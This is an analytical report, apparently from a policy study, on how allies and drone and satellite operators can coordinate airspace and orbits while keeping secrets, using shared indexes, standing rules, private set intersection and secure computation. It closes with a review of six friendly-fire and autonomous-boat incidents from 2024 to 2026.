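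A common platform also gives every ally the same faults. Suppose two allies examine the same friendly aircraft, and each ally's software has a 1% chance of misclassifying it as hostile. The table compares separate systems with independent errors to a single model that gives both allies the same answer.

| Outcome for one friendly aircraft | Separate systems | One common model |
|---|---|---|
| Both allies call it hostile | 0.01% | 1% |
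| At least one ally calls it hostile | 1.99% | 1% |
| The allies disagree | 1.98% | 0% |

The common model halves the risk to the aircraft if either ally can fire alone. But if both must agree before anyone fires, it makes the risk 100 times greater, because the second ally's judgment only repeats the first's. Allies could get most of the benefits of both sharing and independence by sharing the data and interpreting them with separate models.

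NATO's purchase doesn't settle this debate. NATO uses Maven at headquarters, while national forces still own the batteries and aircraft that could shoot at each other. Vice Admiral Morley, quoted by Janes, said NATO was "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He also urged care in "pouring data in and pulling data out". A shared database spreads a wrong entry as quickly as a correct one, and anyone with a stolen login could read whatever it allows.

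### Sharing flight plans only where they meet

Rival drone companies have a strong reason not to use a common database, because their flight plans show where their customers are. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (2021), known as F3548, lets them coordinate while disclosing less. Each drone operator uses a service supplier, a company whose software checks the operator's plans against those of other operators. A plan is one or more volumes of airspace, each with a start and an end time.

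The suppliers find each other through a common index. For each plan, the index stores only an approximate location and the contact details of the supplier that manages it. Suppose operator A wants to fly over a river between 14:00 and 14:20. The check then has four steps:

1. A's supplier asks the index which other suppliers have plans in that area at that time.
2. The index returns the contact details of B's supplier.
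3. A's supplier asks B's supplier directly for the exact volumes and times.
4. If the plans overlap and the regulator does not allow that, the operator that planned first keeps its place. A has to change its plan unless its flight has a higher priority.

The index divides the airspace into coarse grid cells, so it flags every real overlap between the plans it lists. It also flags some flights that are merely close to each other, and their suppliers then exchange details unnecessarily. Smaller cells would reduce this disclosure but would put more precise locations in the index.

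Every plan has a version number that changes whenever the plan does, so a supplier can check that its copy is current. If a drone leaves its planned volume, or its position reports stop for too long, its supplier must publish the area where it may go. Suppliers with flights nearby can then ask for its actual position, which they cannot do while the drone keeps to its plan. In the border example, such a system would have warned ally A when B's drone turned to avoid the storm, if the network was working.

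No single company has to run the index. NASA engineer Rios explains in *Discovery and Synchronization Service Architectural Notes* (2024) that several organisations can each host a synchronised copy, which makes the index more robust and avoids having to "pick a winner". Linking two separate indexes is harder. Rios compares it to two prisoners in different cells playing chess by calling out moves, each with his own board. Allies that insisted on national indexes would have this problem, and a missed message could leave them with different pictures of the same airspace.

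ASTM estimates that checking plans in advance makes mid-air collisions about 100 to 1,000 times less likely. This is a calculation from assumptions about how often drones leave their volumes and how many operators take part. Participation matters a great deal. If 90% of drones take part and drones meet at random, both drones take part in only

0.9 × 0.9 = 81%

of encounters. Even perfect planning would then prevent only 81% of collisions, which is about a fivefold reduction. A hundredfold reduction requires about 99.5% of drones to take part, and a thousandfold reduction requires 99.95%.

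The standard also assumes that operators usually have an internet connection and that a drone can normally stay inside its volume. An enemy that jams the network or shoots at the drones would undermine these assumptions. The standard does not cover last-minute avoidance, and it covers crewed aircraft only when someone has entered their airspace into the system. It also doesn't require fair access, so an operator could reserve a large area early and force others to go round it.

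An outage at a supplier is fairly safe before take-off, because a drone cannot start a planned flight while its supplier's service is down. A bigger problem is that suppliers can subscribe to an area and receive the details of new plans there, even if they have no flight in it yet. A commercial regulator can punish a company that abuses this, but an ally that wanted to map another's surveillance flights could subscribe to the whole border, and so could an enemy with stolen credentials. A military version would need strict limits on the size and number of requests.

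### Agreeing in advance who moves

Two satellites on a collision course can easily avoid each other if only one moves. If both move without coordinating, they may move into each other's new path. For example, if each goes up or down at random, half the time they go the same way and the danger remains.

SpaceX's Starlink satellites maneuver autonomously to avoid collisions, so a NASA controller could not know in advance what they would do. The *Nonreimbursable Space Act Agreement* (2021) between NASA and SpaceX addressed this with a standing rule. When a NASA spacecraft and a Starlink satellite may collide, NASA keeps to its planned path and the Starlink satellite moves. Like the odd lever in the lever game, the rule gives both sides a choice they can pick out without discussion.

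A convention of this kind can work with almost no live disclosure if each side can see the other and tell who it is. Satellites are harder to protect this way because they approach each other very fast and have to plan ahead. NASA and SpaceX therefore exchange far more than the rule itself:

- SpaceX supplies its satellites' predicted paths at least three times a day.
- NASA supplies its own predicted paths and their likely errors to a US military squadron, which compares them with the Starlink paths.
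- NASA gives at least eight hours' notice of an emergency change of path. A Starlink satellite completes about five orbits in that time.
- SpaceX reports any satellite that can no longer manoeuvre as soon as practical.
- The two arrange a backup channel in case the website through which they exchange data fails.

The rule prevents both spacecraft from dodging at once, but neither might move if a Starlink satellite has a broken thruster and NASA holds still and waits for it. The agreement allows for such cases, in which NASA may have to move its own spacecraft. But NASA has to learn of the fault in time, and both sides promise only "reasonable efforts". If a satellite loses its thruster and radio at once, its silence looks like that of a working satellite with nothing to report. A forged message that a Starlink satellite is disabled could also make NASA move when it should hold still.

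NASA also depends on software it did not write, and an independent check of that software would help. The Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA, SpaceX Enter Cooperative Agreement for Automated Collision Avoidance R&D* describes a separate agreement in which another US government office agreed to evaluate SpaceX's collision-avoidance software. Allies could similarly have a trusted third party test a secret system and tell the others only whether it follows the convention.

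A fixed rule is harder to apply when both spacecraft can dodge automatically and neither is the obvious one to stay on course. NASA and SpaceX later tested automated coordination for this case between Starlink and NASA's Starling mission, a group of four small satellites launched in 2023. Software that settles each case separately can choose the spacecraft with more fuel or the less urgent task to move. But it needs timely messages before every manoeuvre, while the 2021 rule still works if a message about an encounter is lost.

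Rules between pairs of partners also multiply quickly. Ten operators would need 45 agreements, and NATO's 32 members would need 496. A general order of precedence avoids this, as long as every system uses the same version. A partner using an old version can hold still while the partner it expects to move does the same.

### Why a hashed flight plan is not secret

Allies might hope to use a hash function to compare their plans without revealing them. The function turns any input into a fixed-length code that is impractical to reverse. The same input always gives the same code, so ally B could hash every place and minute in its plan and send only the codes. Ally A would hash its own plan and look for matches.

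This fails because there are too few possible plans. Divide a region into a million map cells and a day into 1,440 minutes. The number of possible entries is

1,000,000 × 1,440 = 1.44 billion.

Ally A can hash all of them and look up B's codes in the results. At a million hashes a second, which is slow for a modern computer, this takes 24 minutes. Using seconds instead of minutes increases the time to 24 hours, which A can shorten by using more computers.

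Adding a secret number to each entry before hashing keeps outsiders from working out B's plan by hashing every possible entry. But both allies must use the same number for their hashes to match, so A can still try every entry. Hashing therefore protects B's plan from eavesdroppers but gives it almost no protection from A.

### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two allies find the entries their lists have in common while hiding the rest. In one method, each ally keeps its own secret number and uses it to mask the entries on both lists. The result is the same whichever ally masks them first.

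A toy example uses remainders after division by 23. Suppose the hash of a certain place and time is 4, A's secret number is 3 and B's is 5. If A masks the entry first, it calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. B then calculates 18⁵, which leaves 3. If B goes first, it calculates 4⁵, which leaves 12, and A then calculates 12³, which again leaves 3. An entry with a different hash, 9, ends up as 6. A real system uses numbers hundreds of digits long or an equivalent method, so that nobody can work out a secret number from the masked entries.

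The allies compare their plans as follows:

1. B masks its own entries and sends them to A, which masks them again.
2. A masks its own entries and sends them to B, which masks them again and returns them in the same order.
3. A compares the two lists of doubly masked entries. A match shows A which of its own entries is also in B's plan.

A can no longer try all 1.44 billion entries on its own computer, because it cannot apply B's secret number. Every guess has to go through B, which can count the guesses and refuse any beyond an agreed limit.

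*Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020) proposes private set intersection for people checking whether they have been near someone with an infection. Only the user, not the server, learns of a match. The method also checks adjacent points, because two people can stand a metre apart on opposite sides of a cell boundary. Allies would have to do the same. If B adds the eight neighbouring cells, the minute before and the minute after, each minute of its flight becomes 27 entries, and a two-hour flight has up to 3,240.

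*Fast and Fuzzy Private Set Intersection* (2014) also applies the idea to territory. Two imaginary countries, Orange and Blue, want to know whether their planned colonies overlap. They agree on a standard map and compare encrypted versions of their plans. The comparison produces some false overlaps, and a check of the shapes then removes nearly all of them.

The length of each list may still show how much an ally is flying. *Private Set Intersection* (2019) calls hiding the length "a challenging problem", though an ally can disguise the true number by adding dummy entries up to a fixed total. A match also reveals the other ally's position, because an ally that learns of an overlap already knows where its own aircraft or submarine will be. Britain and France could have discovered that their submarines' patrols overlapped only if at least one of them learned roughly where the other's submarine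 was.

The most serious leak comes from made-up plans. If A enters every cell on the map, the matches reveal B's whole plan. Even if A learns only whether there is an overlap, it can find a plan with a single entry by testing half of all possible entries, then repeatedly halving the set that must contain B's entry. With 1.44 billion possible entries, this takes at most 31 questions, because 2³¹ is more than 1.44 billion. If B accepts at most 1,000 entries per question, A may need up to 1.44 million questions. The limit on questions therefore protects B as much as the cryptography does, but it also restricts how many real flights A can check.

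### Calculating a collision risk from secret orbits

Satellite operators need more than a list of matching cells. They know each satellite's position only approximately, so they calculate the probability of a collision. Let *R* be the sum of the two satellites' radii, *x* and *y* the predicted miss distances in two directions, and σₓ and σᵧ the combined errors in those directions. If *R* is much smaller than the errors, the probability is approximately

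*P* ≈ *R*² / (2σₓσᵧ) × exp(−½(*x*²/σₓ² + *y*²/σᵧ²)).

The probability of a collision is about 1 in 1,500 if the satellites' radii add up to 10 metres, their combined position errors are 100 metres in each direction, and they are predicted to pass 200 metres apart. To calculate this, both operators have to contribute a position, an error and a size, any of which may be secret.

Secure multi-party computation lets allies calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) illustrates one form with a simple sum. One owner holds the secret number 25 and another holds 33. Each splits its number into three shares, two of them random, so that the last two digits of the shares' total are the secret number.

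| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Total (last two digits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 25 | 57 | 13 | 55 | 25 |
| Shares of 33 | 44 | 30 | 59 | 33 |
| Sum at each server | 1 | 43 | 14 | 58 |

Each server sees only two numbers that look random. The three partial sums give the correct answer, 58, and nobody has seen both secrets. Adding is fast because each server works alone. Multiplying two secret numbers is slower because the servers have to exchange messages, and division takes longer still. A collision calculation needs thousands of multiplications and divisions.

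ShareSat, a system that the Estonian company Cybernetica is developing with the European Space Agency, uses this method. The servers put the two orbits on a common timeline and find the minute when the satellites are closest. They then check about 100 moments around that minute and calculate the collision probability. The operators learn only which satellites are involved, the probability and the time of closest approach. The process takes about seven minutes per pair.

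The calculation has to be accurate as well as private. Varkel tested how well the servers could estimate a satellite's position between known points. A straight line between the points on either side missed by about 15 km, because orbits curve. A formula that used six points missed by about 3 cm but took nine times as long, at 16 milliseconds per estimate. She used four real trajectories and did not measure how the remaining error affected the final probability.

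Researchers had shown years earlier that the idea could work. *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2013) calculated a collision probability with secret shares. *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) let two operators run the calculation between themselves, without separate servers. Its method combines secret sharing with garbled circuits, in which one computer encrypts the steps of a calculation and the other works through them without seeing the values. The calculation took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

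A few minutes per pair is fast enough when operators have days of warning, but too slow for checking every possible pair of satellites. Two operators with 100 satellites each would have 10,000 pairs to check, which would take one set of servers 49 days at seven minutes per pair. They would first have to use rough orbits that are already public to rule out most pairs.

Brandon, Stillman and colleagues reduced the time to 7.38 seconds for satellites close to each other, using a type of small computer that can tolerate radiation (*The Final Security Frontier*, 2026). Their calculation is different because it tells one satellite how to steer around another. They set a limit of 30 seconds because a satellite's thrusters can make automatic corrections about that often. Air-defence crews may have less than 30 seconds, and they usually aren't dealing with a cooperative target whose computer is ready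 to take part.

Part of the saving came from protecting only what needed to be secret. Ground stations can already see where a satellite is, so Brandon and colleagues left positions unencrypted. They protected the figures for each satellite's measurement errors, because these reveal how good its sensors are. This reasoning is persuasive for satellites but would be wrong for a submarine, whose position is the main secret.

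Brandon and colleagues also found that a satellite that received an exact steering command could work backwards to the other satellite's error figures, which the encryption had hidden. They therefore added a little random noise to the command, and consider deviations of 1–5% acceptable in orbit.

Encryption doesn't stop a partner from cheating. ShareSat's guarantee depends on the servers following the procedure and not pooling their shares. Stronger methods can detect a partner that breaks the rules, but they are slower. In Brandon and colleagues' second task, in which three satellites inspected an object, protection against cheating raised the time from 0.28 to 2.7 seconds.

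Even these methods can't verify that a partner has entered its true orbit. Suppose one operator in the earlier example overstates its error, raising the combined error to 1,000 metres. The calculated risk falls from about 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 20,000, although the satellites are no further apart. Operators commonly consider moving a satellite at around 1 in 10,000, so they could ignore a dangerous pass. If the inputs were visible, an engineer might notice the overstated error.

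The technology is not yet in routine use. In October, Cybernetica (2025) described ShareSat as validated in a laboratory and was looking for a collision-avoidance service to integrate it. The published run times show that the mathematics is practical, but not how operators would handle disputed results, lost keys or a partner that stops answering during an emergency.

### When the partner fails

Each of these arrangements needs a rule for what to do when a partner does not respond; without one, it cannot keep that partner safe. For planned flights, the rule can simply be that an aircraft stays on the ground until the check succeeds. An aircraft already in the air or a submarine already on patrol needs a fallback, such as a reserved area that it can enter without a new agreement. Reserving that area reveals some information, but the allies can do it once, in advance.

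Late data are easier to handle if every message has a reliable timestamp and an expiry time. Protection against impostors requires secret keys, which are difficult to distribute and replace, as they are in IFF. Encrypted computation hides the allies' inputs from each other but does not prove who supplied them. The table assumes that each arrangement has only the safeguards described above.

| Arrangement | What an ally discloses | Silent partner | Late partner | Wrong partner | Impersonated partner |
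|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One common platform | All data that it enters, to users with permission | Its forces disappear or stay at old positions | Everyone sees the same old position | The error reaches everyone | The impostor reads shared data and adds false tracks |
| Index of planned flights | An approximate area, and exact plans where flights are close | New flights cannot start | Version numbers can expose an old plan | A drone outside its volume is a danger until someone notices | False plans block airspace, and the impostor collects real ones |
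| Standing convention | The rule, plus predicted paths in the NASA–SpaceX case | Safe only if the partner can still follow the rule | The partner that moves may avoid an old path | Both may hold still, or both may move | A false message can reverse the roles |
| Private set intersection | The number of entries and any matches | No comparison | The allies compare an old plan | A real overlap goes unnoticed | The impostor tests guesses about the plan |
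| Secure multi-party computation | The agreed result, such as a collision probability | No result | The risk is correct only for the old orbit | The risk is wrong, and nobody can inspect the input | The impostor learns real risks or supplies false orbits |

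## Friendly fire and drone collisions, 2024–2026

Six incidents between February 2024 and December 2026 involved friendly systems that had no arrangement for coordinating with each other, or whose arrangement had stopped working. Nobody died, but the United States lost five fighter jets. In two incidents the sides came from different countries, and in the other four both were working for the United States.

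### The frigate Hessen and an American drone, February 2024

In early 2024, two naval missions were protecting merchant ships in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The United States led one. The European Union had just started the other, Aspides, to which Germany contributed the frigate Hessen. Each had its own chain of command.

Late in February the Hessen's crew detected a drone that was not using IFF. German officials said the crew asked partners in the area whether it was theirs, and that nobody claimed it. The crew then fired two missiles, and both missed, reportedly because of technical faults. The Germans learned only afterwards that the target was an American MQ-9 Reaper.

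Accounts of the Reaper's mission differ. In one version, it was flying for an American counter-terrorism operation separate from both shipping missions, and the officers whom the Germans asked may have answered honestly because they did not know about the flight. In the other, it was supporting the American shipping mission, where someone should have recognised it, and the failure was a simpler one of staff work. A direct line between the two shipping missions would have solved the problem only in the second case.

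The fact that no one claims an aircraft means little unless nearly everyone who might own it has been asked. The Reaper's operators may have had good reason to keep its IFF off, since its replies could have helped an enemy find it. They could still have told the European mission that a drone would be flying in a given area during a period of a few hours, without explaining what it was looking for.

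Like the Hessen's crew, an automated air-defence system would have received no reply. It could have queried more headquarters in less time, but only those whose release rules allowed them to answer.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Much more is public about the American cruiser Gettysburg, because the US Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025. The cruiser commanded air defence for the ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. Its crew and the carrier's pilots belonged to the same navy and used the same codes and data link. No rule on releasing information stopped them from telling each other where their aircraft were.

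The cruiser and the rest of its strike group had little practice together. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) says that a shortage of supply ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser spent seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the group. Air Force Times reports that one strike group official told investigators the exercise had left no time to try a different method when something did not work.

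On 21 December the group launched air strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen. The cruiser's officers had not helped plan the strikes. The air wing had prepared an air-defence briefing, but it had not reached every unit involved, and the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it. The sailors in the cruiser's combat information centre, where the crew follows the air battle, did not understand when the strikes would happen or how the aircraft would return.

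The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected, so commanders switched some of the strike aircraft to defending the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. When the defending aircraft later headed back to the carrier, some radio messages went unacknowledged. The cruiser's watch believed all the friendly aircraft had landed, but at least three were still in the air.

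Several other things went wrong at about the same time. A new watch was taking over, and a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage for the landing and restored it shortly before the shooting. The radar on the group's airborne early-warning aircraft was also faulty.

At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, the cruiser fired at an F/A-18F, labelled "unknown", that was approaching the carrier. The watch had taken it for an anti-ship cruise missile. The two crew members saw the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18F, which had recently refuelled from the first. That crew lit the afterburners and kept their hands near the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The cruiser also tracked a third friendly aircraft as a target but did not fire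 at it.

#### What the ship's equipment could no longer do

The cruiser's IFF had failed intermittently for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of symptoms. The display sometimes showed old replies, or none from Mode 5, the newer encrypted mode. At other times the system did not match its replies with tracks from the group's shared radar network. A valid reply might therefore have reached the ship without changing the label on the track.

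Link 16 had also become unreliable. It went down for about three hours that evening and returned before the shooting. Separately, there was a problem with the messages aircraft send over the link to report their positions and identities. The ship's two main ways of identifying friendly aircraft were therefore both impaired, and according to TWZ, the sailors on duty did not know that the IFF was not working.

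A small calculation shows how this ignorance combined with the belief that everyone had landed. Suppose that a working IFF gets an answer from 99% of friends and never from an enemy. Suppose also that a crew who think all the jets have landed still allow a 1% chance that an approaching contact is friendly, while a crew who know that jets are due put it at 50%. If the contact does not answer, the chance that it is friendly looks like this to the crew:

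| | Crew trusts the IFF | Crew knows the IFF is down |
|---|---|---|
| Crew thinks all jets have landed | 0.01% | 1% |
| Crew knows that jets are still due | 1% | 50% |

The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them. A crew with both false beliefs would be almost certain the target was an enemy when the true chance was 50%. Correcting just one belief would raise the crew's estimate of the chance that the target was friendly to only 1%, and a crew under missile attack might well still fire.

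The carrier could also have told the cruiser how many jets were due, which would have helped the crew check both the contacts and the ship's IFF. If a crew expects three friendly aircraft and gets no reply from any of them, either all three transponders have failed or the ship's own equipment has. If each transponder has a 1% failure rate and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million.

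#### Five minutes without an order

At 11:25 p.m. a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly symbols on a track that others had labelled as a cruise missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The Navy has a code word, "bittersweet", for possible friendly fire. But the battle watch captain gave no order to cancel the engagement or cease fire for almost five minutes.

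That delay matters less for the first two jets, because the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute and only a very quick order could have protected the second crew. A later order could have protected the third aircraft and anyone behind it. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025). They also found that calls to cease fire had gone unheard or ignored.

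#### Crew or equipment?

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's press release, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three contributing factors: too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the duty to speak up when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake. The release does not mention the IFF or Link 16. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article describes IFF and radar malfunctions.

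The full investigation called Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", citing among its reasons the poor state of the IFF and the position reports as well as the crew's lack of proficiency. It also found that sailors across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". By this account, people in the group failed to pass on or act on the information they had. The Navy relieved Hodges of command in January 2025.

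After the shootdown, the Navy put more than $55 million into correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system, which suggests that equipment played a larger role. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem was in how systems worked together and that it affected ships well beyond the cruisers. Some of the more than 30 American warships that had fought in the region may have had the same fault without meeting the combination of circumstances that exposed it, so the earlier absence of shootdowns was weak evidence that the software was safe.

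Both explanations are needed. A working IFF would very probably have identified the jets. But the ship's IFF had failed before, and the investigators concluded that a crew who knew this could have demanded another form of identification. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded the Navy's forces in Europe and Africa, accepted part of the blame for not assessing the combined effect of equipment faults and lack of practice.

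The investigation is strong evidence of what the crews knew, because investigators could question both sides and examine the equipment, but the Navy redacted many of the conclusions. The social pressures on a sailor who doubts his captain have little relevance to AI, but the unnoticed IFF fault is directly relevant because software that relies on a failed input makes the same error. Software could compare expected and received replies every second, but its designers would have to give it the number of aircraft to expect and a way to report that the IFF itself seemed broken.

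### Two drone boats, July 2025

In July 2025 two uncrewed boats collided during a US Navy test off California. Saronic had built one and BlackSea the other; both are American companies that make small autonomous vessels for the Navy. According to press accounts, one boat stalled, and while staff were trying to fix a software fault, the other ran into its side and went over its deck.

According to the accounts, the causes were a mixture of software failure and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separately supplied autonomy software. This suggests a boundary between separately built systems inside a single boat as well as between the two boats. How much each contributed is uncertain, and the public evidence is much more limited than for Gettysburg. It is unclear, for example, whether the moving boat's sensors detected the stalled one, or whether its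 software had any way to determine that the other had stopped.

A message giving the stopped boat's position and saying that it had stopped would have been enough to prevent the collision, without either company revealing a secret. Under international collision rules, a ship that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and others keep clear. Builders of autonomous boats could agree on a digital version, but a boat whose software has crashed may be unable to send it. A safer design would have other boats treat missing status messages as a warning. The messages would have to be frequent, because a boat at 30 knots covers about 150 metres in ten seconds.

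Of the six cases, this one comes closest to involving separately built AI systems, because software was steering and the two boats had different makers. But it is a poor measure of how often such boats collide, since tests are partly meant to find these faults before boats go into service.

### A laser and a border drone, February 2026

In February 2026 the US military used a laser to destroy a US Customs and Border Protection drone near the Mexican border in Texas. Both organizations were trying to control the same stretch of border, where smugglers also fly drones, and the military presumably mistook the drone for a smuggler's. The border agency knew the drone was its own, but that information did not reach the laser's crew in time.

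Public accounts do not show where communication failed. The agency may not have reported the flight, the military may not have announced where it was using the laser, or a message between them may have been lost. A different office would need to fix the problem in each case. But the result closely resembles the loss of ally B's drone in the border example, even though the agency and the military answered to the same president.

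An index of planned flights, like the one that commercial drone operators use, could have flagged the conflict before take-off. To use one, the agency would have had to tell another part of its own government the approximate area and time of the flight. It could also have put an identification device on the drone, though smugglers might then have tried to copy or track the signal.

Crews also have less reason to hold fire when a contact is uncrewed. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 20% chance that a contact is friendly. Firing makes sense only if letting an enemy through is at least a quarter as bad as destroying a friend, because 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Few smuggling flights would meet that standard if the friend might be an aircraft with two people aboard, but many would if it could only be a small drone. Friendly drones may therefore come under fire more often than crewed aircraft, even if the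 shooter knows equally little about both. The same reasoning would apply to an automated laser if its designers weighted the two errors realistically.

### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began military operations against Iran. Two days later, shortly after 7 a.m. local time, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected and survived.

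CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement by the American command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" firing by mistake. It said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that Kuwait had acknowledged the incident. The term "air defenses" can cover fighters as well as the ground-based missile batteries that many people took it to mean.

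Two days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets. It cited three unnamed people who had seen or heard of the initial reports. One American official said the pilot had launched three missiles, and another said this happened soon after several Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace. According to TWZ's 2026 article on the Kuwait shootdown, one of the drones hit a base and killed six Americans.

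Iran claims its own forces were responsible, but the American and Kuwaiti governments both accepted that it was friendly fire, even though this embarrassed them. A government might prefer that story to admitting an Iranian success, but it would have needed Kuwait to take the blame and the anonymous officials to support the story with details of their own. Iran's claim is therefore the least likely of the three accounts.

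The physical evidence fits the newspaper's report fairly well. A video showed one F-15E falling with its tail fins missing and its engines on fire. TWZ notes that larger surface-to-air missiles usually do more damage, and that the survival of all six people suggests small warheads hitting from behind. TWZ could not confirm the report and did not rule out a ground battery.

The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) compares the heat-seeking Sidewinder, which has a 9.4 kg warhead, with the radar-guided missiles an F/A-18 can carry, which have warheads of 20 to 40 kg. The explosion in the video looked small. The F-15E was also flying straight and level when it was hit, which suggests that its crew had no warning. A radar-guided missile should have set off the jet's radar warning receiver, but the F-15E has no sensor that detects approaching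 heat-seeking missiles. This evidence suggests that the missile was a Sidewinder but does not identify who fired it.

#### Why did identification fail three times?

F/A-18s and F-15Es both carry IFF, and the American aircraft were helping to defend Kuwait, so the pilot presumably knew that allies were flying nearby. Three separate transponder failures would be as unlikely here as in the Gettysburg case. A shared cause is much more likely, such as wrong codes in all three jets or a fault in the fighter's interrogator. Alternatively, the pilot may have checked one aircraft and assumed the others were with it, or may not have checked at all.

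Even a complete IFF failure does not explain the decision to fire. As The Aviationist points out, Western air forces normally require a pilot to identify a target by eye if other methods have failed. It was daylight, and an F-15E is much larger and faster than an attack drone. The pilot may have mistaken the jets for Iranian aircraft, but no official has said so. Visual identification from a fast-moving cockpit can also fail, as it did in the 1994 shootdown.

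The public does not know whether Kuwait had the F-15Es' flight plan, whether the pilot was connected to a shared air picture, or what a ground controller told him. These facts would show how well the allies had coordinated. Kuwait flew American-built fighters, so incompatible equipment seems less likely than in many coalitions, but the allies could still have been using different codes or working from different briefings.

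By October the inquiry had published no explanation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, repeats the attribution to friendly fire but gives no cause. According to Air Data News, neither government has confirmed which aircraft or weapon was responsible.

The list records four F-15Es destroyed since the war began, three of them by friendly fire. Friendly fire therefore destroyed more F-15Es than enemy action did. Eight more suffered light damage on the ground. The three friendly-fire losses came from one encounter, so they are not enough to estimate how often such mistakes happen.

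#### Does Kuwait show the peril of AI?

Within days of the shootdown, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) linked it to automated weapons. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had just been in a public dispute with the AI company Anthropic over systems that could make fatal decisions without human input. The article argues that if such expensive and sophisticated equipment can hit three friendly jets, governments should be wary of giving machines a larger role in decisions to fire.

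The article gives no evidence that AI was involved. It mentions the report about the F/A-18 but says most opinion pointed to a Patriot battery, and it cites the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. It also says the cause may have been software, human error or both. Its argument relies heavily on the Patriot explanation because a battery can identify and engage a target automatically. Even if a Patriot battery was responsible, the system's known failures came from fixed rules and poor information, problems that predate modern AI.

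If a pilot fired the three missiles at the three aircraft, the incident is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because a person chose to launch them. The evidence that a pilot fired is incomplete, consisting of anonymous sources and a video. AI could have contributed earlier, for instance by labelling tracks in a command centre, but there is no evidence that it did.

On the best account available, the pilot approved three mistaken shots. This also weakens the common reassurance that automated weapons are safe if a human approves each shot. Human decisions also failed to prevent the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. A machine with the pilot's information could have made the same mistake, and could have repeated it faster if more friendly jets had been in range.

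### An F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, December 2026

On 4 December 2026 a US Air Force F-16 went down near the coast of Oman. The pilot ejected, and several outlets reported that an uncrewed boat rescued the pilot. Two days later CENTCOM said its preliminary assessment was that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (quoted in Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*).

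The command said that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had earlier launched several drones and missiles at merchant ships and American forces. So the F-16, like the jets over Kuwait and the Red Sea, came under friendly fire during or soon after an enemy attack. Mistakes may be most likely at such times, but forces also fire most often then, and three cases are too few to show which explains the pattern.

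Little else is established. Slayton writes that it is unclear whether a missile hit the F-16. The pilot might have ejected to escape one, as the first crew did in the Red Sea. In its statement, CENTCOM did not name the other aircraft's type or say whether its crew received an IFF reply. "Incorrect targeting" could describe a wrong label on a correct track, a missile that locked on to the wrong aircraft, or a mistake by the crew. A case that looks like misidentification can also have another cause. In 2003, the missile that destroyed a Navy F/A-18 had been launched at a false track.

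The inquiry is still open, so the loss adds to the number of incidents but does almost nothing to explain them. It does suggest that common ownership offers little protection. If both aircraft belonged to the US Air Force, neither nationality nor the boundary between services would explain the mistake.

### Secrecy, broken equipment, missing notice or human judgement?

The table compares the causes as far as the evidence allows. "Main" marks the factor whose correction would most probably have prevented the incident.

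| Incident | Secrecy | Broken equipment | Missing notice | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessen, 2024 | Possible, if the drone's mission was secret | The missiles' faults saved the drone | Main | Contributed |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | No | Contributed heavily | Contributed | Main, according to the investigation |
| Drone boats, 2025 | None reported | Main, in the software | Probably contributed | Contributed |
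| Border drone, 2026 | None reported | None reported | Main | Probably contributed |
| Kuwait, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably main, if the pilot account is right |
| F-16, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Gettysburg case could go under broken equipment, because the jets' replies should have identified them. It is listed under judgement because the faults were recurrent and the investigators thought the crew still had enough information. The categories of missing notice and secrecy also overlap. If an American officer kept quiet about the Reaper because its mission was classified, that case would fit both.

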